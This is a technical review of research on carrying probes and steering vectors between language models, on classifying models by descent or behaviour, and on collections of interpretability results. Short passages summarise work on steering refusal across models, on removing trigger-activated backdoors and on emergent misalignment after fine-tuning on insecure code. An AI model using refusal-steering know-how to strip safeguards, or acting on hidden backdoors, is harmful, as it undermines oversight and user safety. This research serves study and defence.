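$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta_S S_\lambda\rVert}{\lVert\delta_S\rVert},\qquad S_\lambda=(X_c^\top X_c+\lambda I)^{-1}X_c^\top X_c$$

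The matrix $S_\lambda$ shrinks the tool in directions that the prompts cover poorly. If $s$ is the sum of the squared activations along one principal direction, $S_\lambda$ multiplies the tool's component along that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and 0 where they do not vary at all.

In the earlier example with two nouns and two verbs, the first coordinate separated nouns from verbs, and $X^\top X$ had 16 and 4 on its diagonal. With $\lambda=1$, a tool along the first coordinate has a coverage of 16/17, or 0.94. If we fit the map on the two nouns alone, coverage is 0, because both nouns have the same first coordinate and centring makes it zero. The map then has no information about where the second model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. Similarly, a map fitted on mathematics problems has little information about where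 the second model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

Their proposition describes how coverage limits the error. It assumes that the target's activation is a linear function of the source's, $y=xA+b+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and does not depend on $x$. If $W_\lambda$ is the fitted map and $\delta_T$ the target's own tool, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_T-\delta_S W_\lambda]=\delta_S\,(I-S_\lambda)\,A$$

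In words, the carried tool differs from the native one only by the part that the ridge penalty shrank away. The angle $\theta$ between the two expected tools satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_S\rVert}{\lVert\delta_S A\rVert}\ge 1$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large if the true map $A$ shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. Even with $\kappa=1$, these values allow angles of up to 28 and 6 degrees, respectively. If $\kappa$ is above about 2.1, the bound for ordinary questions allows any angle.

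The proposition is therefore limited, because it assumes the linear correspondence that makes transfer possible. At middle depth, the linear maps explained only about 47% of the variance for new prompts, and a nonlinear map added about 5 percentage points. The proposition treats the unexplained variance as random noise. If part of that variance depends on the concept, a tool with full coverage could still give wrong results.

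The coverage score predicts success fairly well. Over more than 16,000 runs, its rank correlation with the tool's performance ranged from 0.45 for the sentiment probe to 0.71 for ARC. Refusal steering recovered 99% on average when coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8. But most of this correlation comes from comparing different sets of prompts. On ordinary questions alone, coverage was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with how well refusal steering transferred between models.

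Coverage can thus help decide which prompts to add, but not which source model to use. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues inserted each candidate's mapped activations into the target model and measured how much the target's predictions changed. Choosing the source with the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

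### Where coverage explains the failures

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reported that maps fitted on one domain fail on another. A good explanation is that the fitting data did not cover the second domain. In the newer experiments, a map fitted on one domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. One map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, almost as good as the single-domain maps on their own domains. A map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, so fitting on a variety of domains was not enough by itself.

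In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) successfully used learned maps to transfer steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger in the prompt. They trained each map on data from the task itself, so coverage was probably high. Their success therefore does not show whether a map trained on general text would have been enough.

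Language steering shows a similar pattern within the Gemma 2 family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a steering vector for Bulgarian and English steered the 2-billion-parameter model with 31% accuracy when it came from that model, but 1% when it came from the 9-billion-parameter model. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Transfer worked better for languages that are common in a large sample of web text. Coverage could explain this if the text used to fit the map contained little Bulgarian or Czech, though rare languages may also be harder for the models.

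### Correspondence without saving labels

Transferring a refusal direction from one model to another doesn't reduce the need for labelled data. Fitting a good map requires harmful and harmless prompts, and the same labelled prompts are enough to build the direction directly in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues built it directly with 16 prompts of each kind and recovered 97% of the effect, compared with 103% for the transferred direction. The transfer is useful as evidence of correspondence between the models, because the map takes the source's direction to one that causes refusal in the target, although nobody selected the map for that effect.

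Even so, the direction may not have the same role in both models. When the prompts used to fit the map include many harmful and harmless ones, regression will tend to match the difference between the two groups in the source with the difference in the target, whether or not that difference causes refusal in the source. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones, so the researchers excluded it as a target but kept it as a source. With all the extra prompts, no source, including Mistral, fell below 67% recovery in any run, so a direction that hardly causes refusal in Mistral can cause it in other models.

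The models may share the distinction between harmful and harmless requests without sharing a refusal mechanism. One could check this by replacing the source model with simple word counts for each prompt. If the word counts also produced a working refusal direction, the transfer would be weak evidence that the two models work alike.

The other two tools do save labels. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the carried correctness direction recovered 88%, while the best direction the researchers could find in the target from the same questions recovered −14%. Building an equally good direction in the target took about 25 labelled questions. The saving was larger for sentiment when data were scarce. A probe carried through a map with ten extra unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews in the target.

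### Mapped directions that resemble random ones

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can cause *emergent misalignment*, which is harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. Syed fine-tuned four models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on insecure code, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The main symptom was stray code, which appeared in 4 of each model's 115 answers before fine-tuning and in 43 to 76 afterwards.

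Syed defined the misalignment direction as the average final-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before. Subtracting a model's own direction removed stray code from 21 to 51 answers. Subtracting random directions of the same length had little effect in three of the models, but the result for Gemma depended on which random direction Syed used.

Syed then used ridge regression to map every direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 mapped directions had a clear effect, each removing stray code from between 13 and 46 answers. All six failed Syed's test of specificity, which requires every control to have less than half the effect of the real direction. Each time, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect. The six may still have been better than random, since a control with 60% of the effect would also count as a failure, but they clearly did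 not isolate misalignment.

The size of the push may explain much of this. Random directions barely affected Llama when they were as long as Llama's own direction, but they had a large effect when they were as long as the direction mapped from Qwen. These controls differ mainly in length, so the mapped directions were probably much longer than the native ones. A large enough push may suppress stray code whatever its direction. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction to a given target at the same strength.

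Low coverage is a plausible second cause. Syed fitted the maps on activations for the same 115 prompts, taken before fine-tuning. Those activations can span at most 115 dimensions out of well over a thousand, and they may not vary along the direction in which fine-tuning moves them. Neither paper reports a coverage score for these maps. A direct test would be to fit the maps with activations from the fine-tuned models added, match the steering strength, and check whether the mapped directions then outperform random ones.

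A direction mapped from one model to another can keep its specific effect when the models are more closely related. In *VERS* (2026), a direction that shortens the output of Qwen3-1.7B reduced the number of output tokens by 30% to 35% when mapped into three larger Qwen3 models. A random direction put through the same maps made the output 3.5% to 7.2% longer. This shows, though only within one family, that a linear map can transfer a direction's specific effect and not just a general disturbance.

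### Reading, steering and size

Probes seem to carry over somewhat better than steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared how well each transfers between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUC above chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts).

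The difference is less certain than this count suggests. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers set in advance. The target's own probes had near-perfect AUCs, and near that ceiling even a noticeably worse probe can keep most of the score. On a scale without that ceiling, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the score and outperformed steering in nine cases. The 12 cases are also not independent, because they share models.

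Coverage may explain some of the lost steering effect. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The refusal results show that steering can recover fully when the map covers the right prompts, so steering vectors are not inherently harder to transfer. But if Usama and Chang are right, better coverage will not always help, because a direction that a model represents but does not use could be readable in the target model without giving any control over that model's behaviour.

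The evidence on model size also conflicts. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. Yet Armstrong and colleagues recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering in their two smallest targets, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives more detail on Agarwal's comparison of 20 ordered pairs of five models. Carried vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between carried and native vectors was not statistically significant ($p=0.14$). The native vectors had so little effect that recovery would be a poor measure here. It would be 230% with the baseline as $E_0$.

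Size probably matters when a small model is bad at the task. On ARC, sources with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more on average, while the two smaller ones ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. A model that often cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones has no good correctness direction to transfer. It may still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, which is much easier.

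### Describing activations by their distances

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called *anchors*, and describe each new input by its angle to every anchor:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor. Rotating a model's activations leaves these angles unchanged. The list of angles has the same length in every model, so a probe trained on one model's list can run on another's. These *relative representations* test the Platonic hypothesis fairly directly, since they contain only relations between inputs.

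In a pool of six models, probes carried over from another model kept 91% of the AUC above chance for predicting the correct answer to trivia questions, and 85% for detecting unsafe output. In a separate pool of four, they kept 88% for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. These figures use the source model whose probe worked best on the other labelled models.

Probes trained on BeaverTails, a curated set of safety prompts, reached an AUC of only 0.65 when tested on a different model and on Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations. In the opposite direction, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, the AUC was 0.80. Poor coverage could account for the weaker result, since the Toxic-chat prompts lay further from the anchors than the BeaverTails prompts did.

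Two other failures do not fit this explanation, because the anchors came from the same datasets as the test questions. Carried probes could not predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem (an AUC of 0.52), although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. GPT-OSS was the only model in this test with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but cannot separate it from other differences.

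The second failure was on TruthfulQA, where every carried probe performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, even though that model's own probe did well. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model on the test. The carried probes may detect the answer a model is about to give rather than the correct answer, and the two usually match in accurate models. Consistent with this, probes for the chosen answer transferred almost perfectly, and probes for the correct answer transferred better to more accurate models. If so, more anchors would not help, because the probe learned a property that merely coincided with correctness in the source model.

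### Features and circuits

Individual features are harder to compare across families than whole spaces. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lan and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoder features recur across models, but did not test such features themselves. Any count of matching features would also need a same-model baseline like the one from Paulo and Belrose.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The relations between concepts were more similar across models than the words each vector promotes. For the same concept, the 20 most promoted words in two models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.028, or about one word in common, which is well above the 0.001 expected by chance. Concepts whose relations to other concepts recurred reliably were no more likely to promote the same words. Many of the words were fragments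 or were not English, which may exaggerate the difference between models. Limiting the comparison to English content words raised the overlap to 0.055.

Researchers have tested circuits across families much less than directions. They have to search for a circuit again in every family, because a linear map can convert a direction but not a list of attention heads. Showing that a direction transfers is also weak evidence about circuits, because two models could compute the same property with different heads and then represent it in directions that a map can align. The algorithm for indirect object identification would be a good candidate for a wider test, since Tigges and colleagues have already measured its three steps in several sizes of Pythia. Researchers could run the same search in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, disable the heads for each step, and check whether the steps contribute as much as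 they do in Pythia.

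## How can models be classified, and does the class predict transfer?

Labels such as "seed", "version", "size" and "family" describe only roughly how two models are related. Llama 2 and Llama 3 share a name and a developer, but Meta trained them separately, so neither inherited parameters from the other. Researchers could use a better classification to judge which untested models a finding probably applies to. Trott asks for a typology or "phylogeny" (a family tree like those biologists draw for species) that predicts which pairs of models share mechanisms, and on which axes of correspondence.

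### Four bases for a classification

| Basis | How to assign a class | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Look up the architecture, size, training data and optimiser | Documentation | Differences between seeds, and choices the developer did not record |
| Descent | Find out whose trained parameters the model started from | Documentation or weights | Similarities between models trained separately |
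| Behaviour | Compare outputs on the same texts | Queries, or the probabilities of given texts | Different mechanisms behind similar outputs |
| Internal mechanism | Search for known heads, circuits or features | Weights and activations, plus checkpoints for timing | Anything the search does not look for |

Classifying models by design takes no computation, but information about their design is often missing. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 1.5 million models. More than 60% have no documentation, and fewer than 30% have their source model listed. Even with full documentation, it is unclear which features should define a class. Pythia-410M shares its training data with Pythia-70M and its approximate size with many models trained on other text, so it belongs to several overlapping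 classes. Some important features are easy to overlook, such as the optimiser, which affected how reproducible attention heads were in experiments by Bali and colleagues.

Classifying models by mechanism is closest to what interpretability researchers want, but it is partly circular. Researchers can sort modular-addition networks into Clock and Pizza types only after working out each network's algorithm, and a classification should save them that work. Classifying by mechanism would save work if easily obtained findings predicted harder ones, for instance if models with similar 1-back heads also had similar noun-phrase heads. Most existing methods classify models by behaviour or descent instead.

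### A family tree from sampled outputs

Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, apply the same calculation to language models. A model plays the part of a population, a prompt that of a gene, and the next token that of an allele. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 128 prompts, each the beginning of a line from a collection of mathematics or code.
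2. Have every model continue every prompt 32 times, and keep the first four characters of each continuation. Comparing characters avoids false differences between models that split words into tokens differently.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models from how often they give each continuation.
4. Convert the similarities into distances and build a tree by *neighbour joining*, a standard algorithm that tries to make the path between two models along the branches match their distance.

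If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's continuations of prompt $g$ that are $a$, the similarity and distance are

$$S=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}},\qquad D=-\ln S$$

Suppose there are only two prompts, "The quick brown" and "Mrs". Model A continues the first with "fox" or "dog" equally often, and the second with "Dursley" or "Potter" equally often. A is fine-tuned separately into B, which always continues the first prompt with "fox", and C, which always continues the second with "Dursley". Both are otherwise unchanged. For A and B, the numerator of $S$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=1$ and the sums of squares are 1 and 1.5, so $S=1/\sqrt{1.5}\approx0.82$ and $D\approx0.20$. A and C are also 0.20 apart. For B and C, $S=1/1.5\approx0.67$ and $D\approx0.41$, exactly the sum of the other two distances.

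A therefore lies midway between its two descendants, which is correct. But the distances would be the same if B were the original, A its child and C its grandchild, so we can't tell from them which model came first. Neighbour joining also puts every model at the tip of a branch. This suits living species, whose common ancestors are usually extinct, but Yax and colleagues point out that the ancestors of language models are often still in the collection. In this example we can spot A as an ancestor because its branch has zero length, but ancestors are harder to spot in a noisy tree of a hundred models.

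Two separate sets of 32 continuations sampled from A would be about 0.03 apart, even though they come from the same model, because random variation raises the sums of squares in the denominator. Yax and colleagues likewise found that too few samples make all models look different.

Yax and colleagues applied PhyloLM to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, PhyloLM recovered the true family tree when given mathematics prompts, but with code prompts it got the branches right and the root wrong. In the full collection, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, while Pythia, OPT, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A short distance can result from shared parameters or shared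 training data, and PhyloLM does not distinguish between them.

The method needs only about 4,100 short queries per model and no access to its weights, so it works on some closed models. But many chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so two models sent the same prompt may be continuing different text. Yax and colleagues therefore analysed the models behind these services separately.

The word *evolution* can also mean different things. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a neighbour-joining tree from another measure of behaviour and reports that the tree generally recovers the actual path of evolution, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. In that step, one product succeeded another from the same developer. This is useful for a history of the field, but it gives no reason to expect a probe trained on Llama 2 to work unchanged on Llama 3.

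### A map from shared texts

Researchers can also compare models without generating any text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes 1,018 models by the log-probability $\ell_i(x)$ that each model $i$ gives to each of 10,000 fixed texts $x$. Every model processes the texts once, and its 10,000 numbers serve as coordinates. The difference between two models is then roughly

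$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\mathrm{Var}_x\bigl(\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)\bigr)$$

For each text, one subtracts one model's log-probability from the other's, then takes the variance of these differences across texts. If one model's log-probability is 5 lower than the other's on every text, the variance is zero and the two models count as identical. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from, which is doubtful for weak models.

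Models of the same type tended to cluster on this map, and many of Llama 3 8B's nearest neighbours were versions of it. In other cases, the nearest models were not the most closely related. The nearest neighbour of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the same company, at a distance of 0.194 bits per byte of text. The base model's chat version was almost twice as far away, at 0.364. The ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, a coding model from Google's Gemma family, were all coding models from other developers.

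Someone with a probe for the DeepSeek base model should probably try it on the chat version first, since the two share coordinates and the mixture-of-experts model has a different architecture. If they followed the map, they would choose the wrong model. The map's distances also depend on the texts used, which come from the Pile. Models trained on the Pile are likely to give these texts higher probabilities than their benchmark scores would suggest.

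### Recovering descent from weights

Weights give more direct evidence of descent because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use this to reconstruct family trees without any documentation. They first measure the distance between models $u$ and $v$ by averaging over their $L$ layers:

$$\ell(u,v)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert u_l-v_l\rVert$$

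In a tree of 21 fully fine-tuned models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-to-child fine-tuning steps between two models. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the rank of the difference between their weight matrices works better, since each adapter adds a matrix of known low rank.

Distance does not show which of two models is the parent, so they also calculate the *kurtosis* of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values there are:

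$$k(u)=\sum_l\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u_l-\mu_l)^4\bigr]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u_l-\mu_l)^2\bigr]\bigr)^2}$$

where $\mu_l$ is the average weight in layer $l$. Kurtosis rose almost steadily while models learned from broad data, and fell while they specialised. In a collection of fine-tuned models, the parent should therefore have the higher value. The method groups the models into separate trees by distance, adds a penalty to any link in which the supposed parent has the lower kurtosis, and finds the set of links with the lowest total cost that connects each tree.

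On four collections of 105 image models each, the method got both the position and direction right for 83% to 100% of the links. On a tree with five generations, its accuracy was 79%. It got all but one link right for five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. These are good results, but the researchers gave the method the number of trees and whether each model had been trained broadly or specialised. They also tested it mainly on image classifiers.

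*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether two models started from separate random parameters. If they did, neuron 5 in one has no special relationship to neuron 5 in the other, and renumbering the neurons at random should leave the models about as similar as before. The real numbering would then have only a 1 in 100 chance of giving a higher similarity than 99 random ones. The tests make assumptions about architecture and training, but they are valid whatever data the models learned from, so they avoid PhyloLM's problem of confusing shared data with shared parameters. Among all 210 pairs of 21 open models, they identified every related pair. A second test, which matches hidden activations, also works when someone has changed the architecture or tried to disguise the model.

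Newer methods offer finer classes or need less access. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses patterns in the weight matrices to separate models of independent origin, models in the same series and models with a shared base. *Stemma* (2026) needs only a model's responses, and looks for fine details of behaviour that derived models tend to inherit and separately trained ones rarely reproduce. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most existing methods rely on arbitrary thresholds or pick the most similar candidate, with no guarantee about how often they are wrong. Much of this work is meant for disputes over licences and copying, where it may be enough to know whether one model came from another, but predicting transfer requires more detail.

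### Why a tree can be the wrong shape

A tree gives each model one parent, but developers often *merge* models by averaging their weights. Suppose two models, $u$ and $v$, are each at distance 1 from the base model $b$, and their changes are at right angles. Their average, $m$, is then at distance $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, from $u$, $v$ and $b$. Because these links are the shortest, a tree built from distances will run through $m$ and make at least one of its parents look like its child. The penalty for a wrong direction may not prevent this. Under the formula that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen use, the penalty would be about 0.21 here, so the false link from $m$ to $u$ would have a penalised length of 0.91, still shorter than the true link from $b$ to $u$, which has length 1. They report that they could identify both parents of a merged model in a preliminary experiment, but leave the full problem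 to later work. *modelDNA* (2026) also tries to break merged models down into their sources.

The proposed atlas avoids the problem by using a *directed acyclic graph*, in which a model can have several parents but cannot be its own ancestor. In the part that Horwitz and colleagues drew, about 63,000 models form 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 links between models. A tree allows each model at most one parent, so it would have fewer than 63,000 links and leave out at least 2,000 or so.

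This graph misses some relationships. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. If the student starts from random parameters rather than the teacher's, it does not share the teacher's coordinates, even if it behaves similarly. The atlas defines a link as a transformation of weights, and the paper proposing it lists distillation as an open problem. Training on the same text does not link two models in the graph either, although it may give them similar mechanisms.

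### Does any classification predict transfer?

The decisive test would be to check, across many pairs of models, whether interpretability findings transfer better between models that are closer together in a classification. No published study appears to have done this with any of these trees or maps, though several come close.

Some classifications can predict benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues used PhyloLM similarities to predict the scores of model families they had left out of the training data, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. In the atlas, Horwitz and colleagues predicted the TruthfulQA scores of Mistral-7B's descendants and other relatives by averaging, for each model, the scores of the five nearest models with known scores. The typical error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. These are the right kind of test, but two models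 can have the same score and different circuits.

Trott tested a very simple classification of Pythia models, by size. He used a regression to predict how strongly the 1-back trajectories of two models correlate. Being the same size added 0.05 to the correlation, and each tenfold increase in the size of either model added 0.03. Size, one aspect of a model's design, therefore predicted this correlation, but the test covered only one family. It is weak evidence about timing, since trajectories can correlate highly even when their timing differs, and the 630 pairs come from only 36 models.

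Experiments across families suggest that the family label predicts little about transfer once researchers put both models in comparable coordinates. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, refusal steering transferred equally well within and across families when the map covered the right prompts. Bakker and Louizos tested their distance-based probes on three models from families they had not used to build or select the probes. For the correct answers to trivia questions, the average AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the original pool. This comparison slightly favours the new families because the original average includes the failure on Llama-3.2-3B.

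Two other results from Bakker and Louizos are hard to predict from any single measure of distance. On GPT-OSS-20B, the carried mathematics probes failed but the trivia probes reached 0.94. One distance between GPT-OSS and the source models can't predict both. Transfer also depended on direction. A probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.95 on a 70-billion-parameter one, almost as good as the larger model's own probe (0.96). Probes carried into the smaller model were near chance, although its own probe reached 0.68. PhyloLM's distance, the weight distance and the distance on the log-likelihood map are the same in both directions, so none of them alone can predict this difference.

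The most promising predictor of transfer so far is the change in the target's predictions, which Armstrong and colleagues used to choose a source model. Smaller changes went with better transfer. The rank correlation was −0.64 for the correctness direction on ARC, and −0.46 for refusal among sources for the same target. Measuring this change requires first fitting a map between the two models, so it is a quick trial of a particular pair rather than a classification or prediction based on their history or design.

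A proper test would need several seeds, versions, sizes and families, and more than one kind of finding. Researchers should hold out whole families when checking the predictions, as Yax and colleagues did, because a random split would leave close relatives of the test models in the training data. They should also compare each classification with a simple label such as "same lineage, same recipe or neither". Even a poor phylogeny can distinguish a fine-tuned copy from an unrelated model, so a phylogeny is only worth building if it predicts transfer better than that label.

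### Different classes for different findings

The best classification probably depends on the finding. For example, classification by descent groups the original Pythia-14M with a chatbot fine-tuned from it, but places a model trained with the same recipe and a different seed in a separate tree. This grouping is right for reusing a probe unchanged, because the chatbot inherits the original's coordinates and the model from the other seed does not.

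The training recipe is a better guide than descent to when 1-back heads form. The original and the other seed, which share a recipe, both develop them after roughly 2 billion tokens. The chatbot has no separate date because it inherits its heads from the original. Descent cannot help with a third model trained from scratch, since another Pythia seed and a GPT-2 model would be equally unrelated to the original. Classifying by recipe separates these two cases, and Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of training data suggests that the difference matters for timing.

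Each of these classes may need subdividing too. A quantised copy and a fine-tuned copy are both one step from their parent, but Duan found that probes usually still work after quantisation and often go stale after fine-tuning. The type of update therefore matters as well as the number of steps, and an atlas could record it by labelling each link. For tools transferred through a map, the texts used to fit the map have mattered more than descent or family, and those texts are not a property of the models.

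## How should large collections of findings be organised?

To learn whether any classification of models predicts whether findings transfer between models, researchers would need results on many findings, each tested in many models and described in the same terms. Existing large collections contain either models or interpretability results, and neither kind records which findings held in which models.

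### Collections of models

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a model *artifact*, the one network that people download, from the *procedure* that produced it. They trained BERT 25 more times with new initial weights and data orders. On most benchmarks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 reruns, but it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. These two exceptions may be due to chance or to small differences in training, since the original training text was unavailable and the researchers used a later collection. Either way, the many papers about the original BERT describe an artifact that is unusual in some respects.

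Several collections now let researchers study procedures as well as artifacts, and all of those below are free to download.

| Collection | Contents | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 sizes, 14 million to 12 billion parameters, 154 checkpoints each | Size, training step | Text and its order |
| PolyPythias | 45 runs at 5 sizes, up to 410 million parameters, 154 checkpoints each | Seed, size, training step | Text and training settings |
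| MultiBERTs | 25 finished models, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for each of 5 runs | Seed | Size, text and training settings |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints | Size, training step and stage | Architecture within a run |
| Model Zoos | 50,360 small image networks, over 3.8 million saved states | Training settings | Images within a zoo |

None of these offers many seeds of a large language model. Van der Wal and colleagues limited PolyPythias to models of at most 410 million parameters because of the cost. They note that Madaan and colleagues trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and analysed 21 checkpoints, but never released them.

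The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are much larger, but their checkpoints need careful labelling. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists OLMo 3 checkpoints whose step count restarts at each of three training stages, so "step 8,000" could mean any of three different sets of parameters. The spacing between checkpoints also matters. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. The first checkpoint after initialisation comes at about 2.1 billion tokens, roughly when 1-back heads begin to form in Pythia, so these checkpoints could show that such heads had formed, but not when they started to form.

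The networks in *Model Zoos* (2022) are too different from language models for most findings to carry over, but there are enough of them to test methods of comparison. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes some zoos that vary only the seed, some that vary the network's width, and others that train every combination of settings with ten seeds. Reusing the same ten seeds for each combination removes one source of noise, because researchers can compare, say, two learning rates from the same starting weights, but drawing new seeds each time covers more starting points.

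### Collections of results

The largest public collection of interpretability results is probably Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. As of October 2026 it holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, up from the four that Lin announced in March (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text through a model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page also lets them list the attention heads that score highest on a chosen measure.

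Much of this material comes from developers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, under a licence that permits reuse. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. At four layers per model, the release also varies the dictionary's width and the number of active features in finer steps, and includes extra seeds for one combination of the two. The extra seeds let researchers measure how much two dictionaries for the same model differ, which the first Gemma Scope did not allow because it used a single seed.

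The SAEs for the chat versions are less independent, because McDougall and colleagues made them by training the base models' SAEs further on conversations. This makes the base and chat dictionaries easy to compare, but some of their agreement comes from their shared starting point and would be there even if fine-tuning had changed the model a lot.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides 544 SAEs, two for the residual stream at each layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the wider SAE also has twice as many active features, so a difference between the two SAEs could come from the width or the number of active features. Six of the seven models are base models, but Qwen3.5-27B is a chat model, so it differs from the smaller Qwen3.5 models in training as well as size.

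Even layer numbers differ between the collections. McDougall and colleagues count layers from 0, whereas *Qwen-Scope* counts them from 1, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth layer in the first collection and the twelfth in the second.

### Forty models are not forty samples

Neuronpedia lists 40 models, including 18 Gemma and 12 Qwen models. Eight base models appear alongside their chat versions, so the 40 models belong to at most 32 lineages. The list includes one Pythia model, a 70-million-parameter version that EleutherAI trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine extra seeds at this size, but they used the standard Pile, so even these are not exact reruns of the listed model.

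The list reflects what developers chose to release and what researchers chose to study, the same bias that Trott sees in public models generally. A finding that holds in 30 of the 40 on the list might only reflect Google's and Alibaba's training recipes.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much related samples are worth. Suppose there are $n$ models in groups of $m$ relatives, and $\rho$ is the correlation between relatives in whether a finding holds. The models then carry as much information as

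$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten base models with three fine-tuned versions each make 40 models in groups of four. If $\rho$ is 0.9, they are worth about 11 independent models. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the ten groups as unrelated, while many developers train on overlapping web text and use similar designs.

The *Multi-Bootstrap* of Sellam and colleagues suggests how to put error bars on such counts. They randomly draw seeds and test examples, both with replacement, and recalculate the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on the particular seeds and examples used. For public models, one could draw whole lineages instead of seeds, so that a base model and its chat versions are included or left out together. The error bars would still apply only to models like those that developers publish.

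### What if the seeds don't exist?

Generalisability is hard to study because most models lack extra seeds and checkpoints. Trott argues that this difficulty does not make the question less important, and that existing suites already allow some progress. Not every study needs checkpoints, since a claim about a mechanism's layer can be tested without them. He adds that closing the gap will probably require institutions to coordinate, and asks for more open models with controlled training.

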